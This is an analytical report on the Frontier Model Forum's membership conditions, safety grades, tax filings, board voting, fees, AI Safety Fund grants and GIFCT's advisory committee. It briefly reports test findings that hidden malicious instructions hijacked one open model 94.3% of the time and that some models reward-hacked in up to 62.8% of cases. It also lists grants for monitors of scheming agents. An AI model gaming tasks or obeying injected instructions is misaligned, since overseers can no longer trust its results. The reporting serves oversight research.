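Larkfield's documentation has a paragraph on misuse, and its licence forbids illegal uses. To meet the condition on guidelines, it should write a safety framework, which a small team could do in a few months. A bigger problem is that its chief executive tells interviewers that talk of catastrophic risk is exaggerated. The Future of Life Institute made a similar criticism of Mistral, a French developer, saying that its leaders downplay and sometimes dismiss frontier risk. Larkfield can publish a sentence acknowledging the risks, but it is unclear whether the Forum would weigh it against the interviews.

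The condition on delaying or suspending deployment is the hardest for Larkfield to meet. Because it cannot recall an open-weight model, it must review the model before uploading it. It should also test the model with the safeguards removed, since users can remove them with further training. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, hidden malicious instructions compromised an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time, against 2.3% for the best Google model. Larkfield's strongest evidence would be a dated record of an upload it postponed because of a test result. If it has never postponed one, it needs a written rule naming the person who can do so.

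Larkfield has a better argument than most on outside research, because anyone can study its models without asking permission. OpenAI and Anthropic offer less access. The Forum could reply that those studies come too late to prevent a release, and ask for a few weeks of outside testing beforehand. Larkfield would find it harder to study societal impact, because it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. It could pay a university group to survey the products built on its models.

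The remaining condition is the three-year commitment, but Larkfield may have money for only 18 months, and it has two safety specialists to cover four workstreams (biology, cyber risks, AI security and safety frameworks). It could meet most of the conditions within a year, largely by writing down things it should be doing anyway. Members opposed to admitting it could cite its irreversible releases, though its supporters could answer that Meta was releasing open weights when it joined.

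### Do members have better safety records?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition was still the newest on its website in early December. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas within their expertise against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The table includes the three areas that are close to the Forum's conditions.

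| Company | Forum member | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C- |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- |
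| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The four members that the Index grades all scored higher than the five non-members it grades, averaging 2.07 compared with 0.64. The Index does not cover the other two members, Amazon and Microsoft.

xAI is the most interesting non-member because it is an American company with a published safety framework, and so meets the Forum's condition on guidelines at least on paper. It would have trouble with the condition on reviews. The reviewers found no procedure that connects its danger thresholds to decisions about deployment, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

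The gap is recent. In the previous edition, from December 2025, xAI came fourth and Meta sixth, behind Z.ai, according to Fortune (2025). Meta had been a member for a year and a half by then. The founders have come out near the top each time, but they set up the Forum because they were already interested in safety, so their grades are weak evidence of what membership does for a company. Meta's rise might be partly due to the Forum's guidance, but it could equally be due to the Seoul pledge or to laws that now require frameworks.

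Wang and colleagues' study found a similar divide, with Forum members meeting 74.4% of the indicators on average and the other ten companies 40.7%. The comparison is partly circular, because Forum membership was the main way to earn one of the 30 points, but that point is worth only 3.3 percentage points of the gap of about 34. A larger problem is that the non-members included companies such as Apple, Palantir and Salesforce, which are hardly comparable with OpenAI.

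Wan and colleagues ranked 13 companies on transparency, and the five forum members among them placed in the middle, from fourth to eighth. IBM, which is not a member, came first with 95 points, and xAI, also not a member, shared last place with 14. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one.

A company with a respectable safety framework can still have a model that behaves badly. Gray Swan's tracker, which tests models rather than company policies, gives the most mixed results. One of its measures is reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, two Anthropic models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

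### Arguments over the Index

One common criticism rests on that difference between policy and product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, found it odd that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, was also answering questions about a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Iran. The Index covers military use as one of its 37 indicators.

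The Institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on what companies publish, cannot verify their statements, and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. A careful but secretive developer would therefore get a bad grade. The Institute defends its grading as an outside check on companies that otherwise vouch for themselves. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the first edition was not meant to shame anybody, and has blamed the poor results on a lack of regulation.

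Two of the indicators deserve more suspicion than they have received. One gives credit for answering the Institute's own questionnaire, which favours the Forum's members, since all four that the Institute graded replied, while Z.ai was the only non-member to do so. xAI had replied for earlier editions, and it fell to seventh place in the first edition for which it did not. The other indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for a policy disagreement.

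Both indicators belong to the information sharing area. Without that area, Meta, the weakest member, would still score at least 1.2, and no non-member would score more than 0.9. The 2026 ranking of members above non-members therefore does not depend on the questionnaire or the statement, although xAI's silence may have lowered its scores in other areas, because the reviewers also used the replies to judge governance and outside testing.

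## Charter, board and membership fees

Each member company of Frontier Model Forum Inc. has a vote, may appoint a director, and pays a yearly fee. The forum is a Delaware corporation with an address in Palo Alto, California. Under US tax law it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a business association that serves an industry's common interest and generally pays no income tax on its members' fees.

### The legal form

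The 501(c)(6) class includes chambers of commerce, real estate boards and similar bodies "created for the improvement of business conditions", according to ProPublica's *Economic Forum*, a database entry on an unrelated association. Charities fall under 501(c)(3), whose qualifying purposes include education, science and "testing for public safety", according to ProPublica's entry on one charity, *Fourth Freedom Forum Inc*. Testing for public safety sounds closer to the Forum's work than improving business conditions does. But a charity must serve the public and cannot exist mainly to benefit private parties, which would be awkward for a body whose members send each other confidential warnings.

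Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but not gifts to a business association. Member firms can usually deduct their membership fees as an ordinary business expense, except for any part that pays for lobbying.

Unlike a charity, which may do only a limited amount of lobbying, a business association may lobby as much as it likes on matters that concern its industry, and many exist largely to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's policy against lobbying is therefore voluntary. On its first tax return, the Forum reported spending no more than $2,000 on lobbying and taking no part in political campaigns, which is consistent with the policy. The tax definition of lobbying mostly covers legislation, elections and contact with very senior officials, so a formal comment to a government agency would usually not count.

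The Forum must file a Form 990 each year, a tax return that covers its revenue, spending, directors, officers' pay and governance. It must show its last three returns to anyone who asks. The form does not require a business association to publish what each member pays, and the Forum does not publish these amounts.

### Revenue, spending and pay

Siviq, a website that republishes the tax filings of US non-profits, has the Forum's return for its first year, July 2023 to June 2024. That year is labeled FY2023 in the return but FY2024 in the Forum's annual report, so the table identifies each year by the month it ended. The figures for the second year and all the percentages come from the annual report.

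| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,001,096, including $2,000,000 in members' fees | $3,000,000 (operating revenue) |
| Spending | $1,026,420 | No total in the annual report |
| Share spent on programmes | 55% | 61% |
| Share spent on administration | 42% | 35% |
| Share spent on development | 3% | 4% |
| Officers' pay | $288,172 | No figure in the annual report |

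The Forum's second-year return was due by May 2026 even with the longest extension, so anyone who wants the missing totals can ask the Forum for a copy.

In its first year the Forum spent about half of its income and kept the other $974,676. It had too few staff to spend much more. Meserole arrived in October 2023, and the Forum hired its second employee in March 2024. Pay, payroll taxes and benefits came to $401,888. Legal fees were the next largest cost at $202,278, a fifth of all spending, in a year when the Forum was writing its founding documents. It also spent $165,105 on advertising and $73,882 on travel.

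The return gives two figures for Meserole's pay. The list of officers shows $88,172, but the statement of expenses shows $288,172 for officers and directors together, and the directors were unpaid. The smaller figure probably covers only the last months of 2023, because the form requires individual pay by calendar year and expenses by tax year. The $200,000 difference would match half a year at a salary of $400,000, though the return does not give an annual salary. The Forum reported that independent people set the salary using data on comparable jobs.

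An accounting firm prepared the return, but no independent accountant had audited or reviewed the Forum's financial statements, which is common for an organisation with a budget of a million dollars. The Forum also reported having no whistleblower policy, which the law does not require. An office with two employees may not have needed one, but a safety body might want one because an engineer at a member firm could learn in a working group that a company was misreporting its tests. The Forum may have adopted a policy since.

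### What a charter and bylaws settle

A Delaware corporation has two founding documents. The charter, which Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation, is short. The founders file it with the state, and anyone can order a copy. The bylaws contain the detailed rules, and the corporation does not have to file them.

The two documents set out the Forum's purpose, who can be a member and what vote members have, how directors are chosen, how many votes a decision needs, what the officers do, how directors' conflicts of interest are handled, and how these rules can be changed. Neither appears on the Forum's governance page or in its annual report, but the Forum has disclosed some of their contents, mostly in answers on its tax return.

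| Matter | What the Forum has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Its three mandates |
| Classes of member | One class of voting members |
| Board seats | Each voting member appoints one director |
| Votes needed for a decision | Not published |
| Officers | An executive director, who is also the secretary |
| Conflicts of interest | A summary of the policy |
| Changing the rules | Not published, but nobody outside the board has to approve governance decisions |
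| Removing a member | Not published |

One question on Form 990 is whether an organisation makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. The Forum replied that it had spent its first year developing "these foundational governing documents and policies", had added information on governance and membership to its website, and planned to do more the next year. In 2026, the website's description of governance is still a few sentences long.

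The public may also be able to see the bylaws if the Forum applied to the tax authorities for recognition of its tax-exempt status. An applicant must show its application to anyone who asks, and the bylaws are normally attached. However, a business association can claim the status without applying, and it is not clear whether the Forum applied.

The conflict-of-interest policy is standard. Every year each director signs a statement that they have read it and agree to follow it, and certain people also disclose their financial interests and family relationships. The policy covers a director who owns shares in a supplier, but it does little about one whose employer would prefer a lenient safety threshold, because each director is there to represent their employer.

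The return also records that the Forum established "a corresponding application process for new members" in its first year. Since no governance decision needs approval from outside the board, the board probably makes the final decision on applicants.

### The operating board and the executive director

The operating board has one representative from each member firm. The tax return lists the first year's directors, and the Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 annual report lists the board.

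| Company | Director in the year to June 2024 | Director in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jack Clark until October 2023, then Michael Sellitto | Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs |
| Google | Nicklas Lundblad | Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer |
| OpenAI | Anna Makanju | Sasha Baker, head of national security policy |
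| Amazon | None listed | Nicole Foster, director of Amazon Web Services global AI/ML |
| Meta | None listed | Polina Zvyagina, director of AI policy and governance |

Amazon and Meta had joined only six weeks before the first year ended, which may be why the return lists no director for them.

Most of these directors work on policy or public affairs, and none has a title that suggests running safety research. That background suits a board that decides what companies may tell each other and what the Forum may publish. It is less suited to judging whether a proposed test for biological risk is any good, so the board must rely on the Forum's staff and the technical experts in its working groups.

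The Forum says that the executive director leads the organisation and the board oversees it. According to its tax return, Meserole worked 40 hours a week and each company director worked one. In an hour a week, the directors can do little more than approve budgets and priorities and settle disputes, so Meserole and the staff must do nearly everything else. Meserole signed the return, and the board received a copy with its bimonthly update and could correct it. The board also kept a record of how the Forum had set the executive director's pay. The Forum has not published which decisions Meserole can take alone. The most important question is probably whether Meserole can publish a paper that one member dislikes.

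The return also lists five voting board members, four of them independent. "Independent" here means roughly that the director receives no pay from the organisation and does no significant business with it. A Microsoft executive on the Forum's board therefore counts as independent. The board had only four company directors at the end of that year, and the return lists Meserole as both a director and an officer, so the fifth vote was almost certainly his. The annual report names only the six company representatives as board members, which leaves it unclear whether he still has a vote.

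### An illustration with six votes

The Forum has not published its voting rule, so the following arithmetic is only an illustration of how much the rule matters. If a board has *n* votes and a decision needs *q* of them, the number of votes that can block it is

$$b = n - q + 1$$

| Board | Rule | Votes needed | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six companies | More than half | 4 | 3 |
| Six companies | Two-thirds | 4 | 3 |
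| Six companies | Three-quarters | 5 | 2 |
| Six companies | Unanimity | 6 | 1 |
| Six companies and the executive director | More than half | 4 | 4 |
| Six companies and the executive director | Two-thirds | 5 | 3 |
| Six companies and seven outside directors | More than half | 7 | 7 |
| Six companies and seven outside directors | Two-thirds | 9 | 5 |

With six seats, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both require four votes, so three firms can block a decision. If the four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, voted together, they could pass anything under either rule over the objections of Amazon and Meta. Under a two-thirds rule, a seventh member firm would raise the requirement to five votes, which would give the founders a reason to hesitate over a new member that had nothing to do with its safety record.

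A unanimity rule gives every firm a veto. This suits the exchange of sensitive information, since no company would share much if the others could vote to publish it. But it works poorly for setting safety thresholds, because the company with the weakest safeguards could block any threshold it doesn't already meet.

If the executive director has a vote and decisions need a simple majority, three firms can no longer block a decision by themselves, and a full board cannot tie. The director, whom the firms employ, would then decide any question on which they split three to three.

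Seven outside directors could outvote all six firms on a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule they would still need the votes of two companies, and five companies could block them. Whether adding outsiders would take control from the companies therefore depends on the voting rule. Adding them would also require a change in the Forum's rules, because at present only voting members can appoint directors. The current board would have to agree to that change and would lose control as a result.

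Under Delaware law, if an organisation sets no rule of its own, a majority of its directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of six, four directors could meet and three of them could decide for the whole Forum. The Forum's own rules are probably stricter, but that is a guess.

Formal votes may be rare. A member that loses an important vote can stop taking part, and once its three years are over it can leave and stop paying its fee. The board therefore has good reason to seek a compromise before voting.

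### Membership fees

The Forum has not published what its members pay, but its accounts suggest an equal fee of $500,000 a year. In its first year, when it had four members for all but the last six weeks, it recorded exactly $2,000,000 in fees, and at the end of that year others still owed it exactly $500,000. In the second year, with six members, its operating revenue was $3,000,000. Unequal fees could add up to the same totals, and the second-year figure is rounded, but an equal fee is the simplest explanation. If that is right, a new member would commit to $1.5 million over the three-year minimum term.

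That sum is trivial for Google or Amazon but a serious expense for Larkfield, the imaginary open-weight developer with 400 employees. Suppose, using invented figures, that Larkfield has $100 million a year in revenue and becomes the seventh member, and that the Forum now needs $3.5 million a year. The seven members have a combined $200 billion in AI revenue, of which the largest, Firm A, has $60 billion and the second smallest, Firm F, has $9.9 billion. The Forum could charge every member the same fee, charge in proportion to AI revenue, or charge each firm $100,000 and divide the remaining $2.8 million in proportion to AI revenue.

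| | Equal fee | Fee by revenue | Mixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, per year | $500,000 | $1,050,000 | $940,000 |
| Firm F, per year | $500,000 | $173,250 | $238,600 |
| Larkfield, per year | $500,000 | $1,750 | $101,400 |
| Larkfield, over three years | $1,500,000 | $5,250 | $304,200 |

Under the equal fee, Larkfield would spend half a per cent of its revenue on membership, about 600 times the share that Firm A would spend. The same money would probably pay for a third safety specialist. Larkfield also has cash for only 18 months, so it cannot yet fund half of the commitment. An equal fee can keep out a small developer that has met every safety condition, even if nobody votes against it.

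A fee based on revenue would solve that problem but create others. Firm A would provide 30% of the budget instead of 14%, so its threat to leave would carry more weight, and it might ask for more than one vote. Members would also have to report their AI revenue to a body that their competitors run. A commitment to pay only $1,750 a year would no longer show that a firm was serious, and showing this seems to be one purpose of the three-year term. The mixed fee looks like the best of the three for a forum that wants small members. The Forum could also cap any one firm's share of the budget, though the other members would then pay somewhat higher fees.

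### The AI Safety Fund

Fees pay for the Forum's own staff and projects, while the money for outside research came separately, through the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, published in October 2023, lists the fund's planned contributors as the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Later announcements name Schmidt Sciences in place of Schmidt. The pledges came to more than $10 million, and the 2025 annual report describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. The Forum has not published how much each donor gave, so it is impossible to tell whether most of the money came from industry.

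The fund's main purpose was to develop ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. The Forum also saw the fund as part of meeting a White House commitment to help outsiders find and report flaws in its members' systems.

The Meridian Institute, a US non-profit, administered the fund for the donors, with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, people with experience in grantmaking, and experts from AI companies. Tax rules may help to explain this arrangement, since donors cannot deduct gifts to a business association. The Forum's first tax return shows no donations received and no grants paid, so the fund's money did not pass through the Forum's books that year. The two organisations may still have been close, since Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) presented the Forum as a partner and promised to draw on the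 expertise of its member companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* announced the first round in April 2024. Meridian gave these grants to researchers it had approached, without an open competition. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000. They included SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and Nemesys Insights, which wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model helps with bacterial weapons. Choosing recipients this way is quick, and there were few specialists to choose from, but it excluded researchers nobody had thought of.

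The AI Safety Fund's second grant round was open. Its *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on cybersecurity, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. The criteria included feasibility, technical qualifications and plans for peer review. The RFP also contained the fund's clearest statement of independence so far, which described the fund as "independent of its funders" and said that critical views of them would not rule out a grant. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy.

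One condition favoured the companies, whether or not anybody intended it. In both rounds, projects had to study versions of frontier models that companies had already deployed, and the 2024 request took its definition of a frontier model from the Forum's website. The deployment requirement meant that the fund could not pay for research on models that companies use only internally, which may be more capable than the ones they sell, although independent researchers would have struggled to get access to those models anyway.

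Proposals on cybersecurity were due by January 20, 2025. On May 12 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would begin winding down. It blamed a shrinking pipeline of projects and the funding available to US non-profits after recent changes in policy. The Forum, which dates the announcement to June, then took over managing the fund. It awarded the second round in November 2025 and announced the awards on December 11, almost eleven months after the cybersecurity deadline.

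Eleven recipients shared more than $5.2 million, about $473,000 each on average. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists them:

| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without access to a model's internal workings |
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect proteins that mimic biological threats |
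| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many AI agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the gap between safety and adversaries in language models |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | Comparing people's cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark for "ICS", probably industrial control systems, and a study of how much AI helps people |
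| SecureBio | Testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents |

More than 100 teams had applied, so roughly one in ten succeeded. The Forum described the selection as "a rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers. Meridian ran the fund when the applications arrived, and the Forum ran it when the awards came out. It is unclear who made the final choice or whether experts from the companies had a say.

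According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to progress in AI safety and security. The two rounds total $9.2 million, so at most $2.8 million of the $12 million remains, before administrative costs. In his letter in the annual report, Meserole writes that more than $10 million has already been allocated, which would leave less than $2 million.

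The takeover removed the main safeguard between the companies' money and the choice of research. A business association whose board consists of AI companies now manages a fund that pays people to find faults in those companies' models. The list of grants shows no sign that this has done harm. A monitor for scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing its own aims), for example, could well embarrass a developer. But bias in the selection would be visible mainly in the rejected proposals, which are not public.

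### Does industry money bend judgement?

Credit-rating agencies are the standard warning about evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to grade them, and investors rely on the grade. The agency knows that a harsh grade may send the company to a competitor next time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed in value. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider this the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluators. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi now directs the Brookings programme that Meserole left to lead the Forum. They wrote in July 2026 about plans for a self-regulator, but the argument applies to any safety body that depends on the companies it deals with.

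It applies to the Forum only partly. The Forum does not grade its members, so they cannot buy a grade, and no competing forum offers them more lenient treatment. When a member reports a new jailbreak through the information-sharing channel, it makes little difference who paid for the channel, because the other members need the warning to be accurate.

Membership fees could matter much more in the Forum's guidance. The May 2025 paper on biosafety thresholds, for example, reflects what the Forum called an emerging industry consensus. A strict threshold would require every company that paid for the paper to spend money or delay a product. Even if no one pressures them, staff who know what the board will accept may never propose anything stricter. If members pay equal fees, losing one would cut the Forum's income by a sixth.

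Nguyen and colleagues propose separating three kinds of work and paying for each differently. The first is writing safety specifications, the documents that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral funders from outside the industry would pay for these, and "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence them. The second is building shared testing tools, which companies would pay for through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a developer of common AI benchmarks. Evaluations would then fall to institutions with a record of serving the public interest, such as RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group.

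They do not think a better board would be enough. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives, but they point out that people still worry the public governors' own conflicts of interest can shift over time and move the board away from public priorities.

Under the proposal, the Forum could keep using members' fees to run its information channel and pay for test tools. It would need other funders for its work on thresholds, or would have to leave that work to someone else. The proposal's weakest point is that it does not identify who these neutral funders would be.

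The main reply to the objection is that only industry can pay for this work. Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, access to the model, and engineers whom AI companies can pay far more than a government or university can. The critics agree that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies, describe people who can test such models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and write that industry "can fund and staff most of what is missing". But they think industry cannot supply a neutral convener. They also want companies to commit money for several years and tie it to model access, including for models that are not on the market, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either one. The Forum's published conditions require three years of funding but do not mention access.

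Meridian's closure also supports the reply. Meridian was the fund's neutral administrator, and it ran out of money when the climate for US non-profits worsened. Public money has its own problems, since a government can cut the budget or steer research towards its own interests.

A mixed model is possible, however, in which companies contribute much as they did to the AI Safety Fund but a public body runs the project. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million the fund had raised, and Microsoft is also a partner. More than 800 teams applied to the first round, and the fund announced 60 grantees.

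The claim that only industry can pay is also much stronger for testing than for writing specifications. Computing and shared tools are expensive, and the critics would let companies pay for them. Defining an adequate test costs much less. The Forum spent about a million dollars in its first year, including lawyers and advertising. A few foundations could cover a sum like that, and charitable donors have already given to the AI Safety Fund. Specification writers would still need to talk to engineers who have worked on the newest models, nearly all of whom work for the companies. But a company can send an engineer to explain how a test works without also paying the people who decide what counts as a pass.

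## Advisory boards and the part of civil society

When the founders launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they promised an executive board to lead its work and an advisory board of outsiders to help guide its strategy. The executive board became the operating board of member companies, but there is no public sign that the Forum ever appointed the advisory board.

The promise of an advisory board appears in Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the website's copy of the launch text. Three months later, Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023) still described the board as planned. A later version of the Forum's mission page was more specific and described a planned global board of leaders from across the field, "including academia and civil society". That version already contained the twelve-month definition of a frontier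 model, which the Forum had adopted by September 2024. In 2026 the page no longer includes the sentence about this board, and it names an executive director and an operating board of member representatives but no advisers.

The Forum also reworded its second aim, which had been to advance "independent research and science of frontier AI safety", and dropped the word "independent". The change may only be editorial, since the Forum still runs a fund for outside researchers.

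The Forum has not explained why it dropped the board. A lack of staff could explain the absence of a board in the first year, when the Forum had two employees, but hardly in 2026. The members may also have felt less need for outside advisers once governments had set up their own testing institutes. Academics and non-profits still take part in the Forum's work through its grants, and one of its mandates is to share information with civil society, but the Forum chooses whom to involve and when. Its published rules give nobody outside the member firms a right to see a draft or to get an answer to an objection.

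### How much influence outsiders can have

Suppose the Forum is writing a paper on when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards, and some outside biosecurity researchers think the proposed threshold is too lenient. Their options depend on their formal position.

If the Forum only consults researchers on a draft paper about safety thresholds, they send comments and nobody else learns what they wrote. If they can publish their advice, a legislator can read their objections next to the paper. If they have a right to a written reply, the board must change the threshold or give reasons, which people can later check against what happened. The right to propose agenda items matters earlier, because a board can avoid a subject it dislikes by never discussing it. With a vote, the researchers hear the companies' arguments and can record their dissent, though the companies may outvote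 them. With a veto, they can stop the paper, which can prevent bad guidance, but the companies might then publish nothing and go back to setting their thresholds privately.

Each of these powers is worth little if the companies control the people who hold it. The table gives terms that would suit each power, though real bodies mix them.

| Power | Who appoints the outsiders | Who pays them | What they may see | How they can be removed |
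|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | The forum's staff invite them | Usually nobody, apart from expenses | The draft in question | The staff stop inviting them |
| Publishing advice | The forum at first, then the committee itself | The forum pays expenses and a secretary | Drafts and work plans | Their term ends, or the committee votes them out |
| Written reply | The committee, with the board's endorsement | The forum, from a budget fixed in advance | Also a record of the board's decisions | A vote of the committee |
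| Proposing agenda items | The committee elects a chair who attends board meetings | The forum pays the chair a fee | Board papers before each meeting | A vote of the committee |
| A vote | Outside groups each choose a director | Foundations, or the forum at a fixed rate | Everything the company directors see | Only the group that chose the director |
| A veto | Outside groups, as for a vote | Money the companies cannot withhold | Everything, with the evidence behind it | The other outsiders, for misconduct only |

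The Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups, handles appointment well. Civil society organisations join as members in their own constituency, which reviews new applicants.

Votes become a veto when there are enough of them. If a board has *c* company directors and *o* outsiders, and a decision needs at least a fraction *r* of all the votes, the companies cannot pass anything by themselves when

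$$o > \frac{c\,(1 - r)}{r}$$

If the Frontier Model Forum's six companies all voted together, outside directors would need four seats to block them under a two-thirds rule, three under a three-quarters rule and six under a simple majority. These figures leave out any vote of the executive director. With only three seats under a two-thirds rule, outside directors would have votes and access to the papers, but could not stop a decision that all six companies supported.

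### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Meta, Microsoft and Google, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, also help run an older safety forum, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which has had an outside committee since at least 2021. GIFCT began as a project of Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Its members share "hashes", digital fingerprints that let one platform recognise a terrorist video that another has found. Their shared database held about 2.4 million hashes in 2025, according to GIFCT (2026). Like the Frontier Model Forum's channel for jailbreaks, it lets competitors warn each other about people who abuse their products.

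GIFCT publishes admission criteria that are easier to check than the Frontier Model Forum's. According to GIFCT's membership page, an applicant needs:

1. a public policy that explicitly prohibits terrorist or violent extremist activity;
2. a way to receive and act on users' reports, and to hear appeals;
3. a desire to explore new technical solutions;
4. regular public transparency reports with data on the content it takes down;
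5. a public commitment to human rights that refers to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights;
6. support for civil society organisations that challenge terrorism and extremism.

An outsider can verify several of these on the applicant's website. The third is very easy to meet, since a company can do so by expressing interest in the hash database. Under the sixth, an applicant should be able to explain how it is seeking to work with civil society groups. GIFCT's staff help applicants meet the criteria and check that existing members still do, which the Frontier Model Forum has no published procedure for. Members pay yearly dues that depend on their tier.

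GIFCT can be open to new members because a bigger network finds more terrorist content. It had 32 members at the end of 2024. *Our Impact in 2025* (GIFCT, 2026) reports that a record seven joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic. After its annual member meeting, GIFCT (2026) reported that it had 44 members by November 2026.

The companies keep control through the board. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats as founders, and the wider membership elects up to two more companies each year. Discord and Twitch won those seats for 2026. Twitch belongs to Amazon, so four of the five companies on the board are members of the Frontier Model Forum or subsidiaries of one.

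A founding company's permanent seat can become a problem when the company changes. New India Abroad's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*, citing The Sunday Times, reported concern within GIFCT about Hamas content on X, formerly Twitter, while X sat on the board. Musk had let banned extremists back onto the platform and dismissed much of its moderation staff. X later left the board. Under its published terms, the advisory committee has no say over who keeps a board seat.

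### The rights of GIFCT's advisory committee

In early 2025 the Independent Advisory Committee (IAC) consisted of eight governments, two international organisations and ten civil society members. Governments on the committee must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to protect human rights online.

The committee's powers have grown. GIFCT's interim terms (2021) required the board to provide a secretariat, cover the costs of non-governmental members on request, and give civil society members time to talk to the board. Under GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026), the board must also respond formally to the committee's recommendations and send it summarised minutes. The committee meets every quarter before the board does, so that its comments can reach the board two weeks before it meets. The committee's chair sits on the board without a vote and can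 raise subjects there, but the terms do not guarantee that the board will put them on its agenda.

The committee largely chooses its own members. It advertises vacancies and recommends people, and the chair of the operating board endorses them. The committee also elects its own chair, whom the board endorses. The board writes the chair's job description, which the committee must approve. This division is reasonable, provided the board never refuses an endorsement for the wrong reasons. The terms do not specify what happens if it refuses one.

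Committee members are volunteers, but GIFCT pays the chair as a contractor. It also employs the secretariat, which the chair co-manages. Members should not normally seek grants from GIFCT or join its working groups, since either could compromise their independence. The chair's pay is an exception to this separation, and the board approves the budget that covers the committee. The pay is defensible because without it only people with wealthy employers could do the job, but a fee fixed for the whole term would protect the chair's independence better than one that depends on each year's budget.

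The current chair, Jonathan Russell, works for a non-profit, Violence Prevention Network. He previously worked on terrorism prevention in Meta's safety policy team (GIFCT, 2025), and Meta chairs the operating board in 2026. Russell knows how a platform makes decisions, which an adviser needs, but a strict independence rule would require a review of his past work at Meta.

Staff must send the committee relevant board materials before its meetings and answer its requests for information "to the extent it is possible". Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

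Two thirds of the committee can expel a member for misconduct, and members who miss too many meetings lose their seats. If the chair breaches the terms, or most of the committee complains, the board asks the vice-chair to take over temporarily. The weak point is the definition of misconduct, which includes harming "the reputation and goodwill" of GIFCT and so could cover a civil liberties group that publicly criticised the hash database. At least the other members of the committee, not the companies, would decide whether to expel the group.

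### What the committee asked for and what it got

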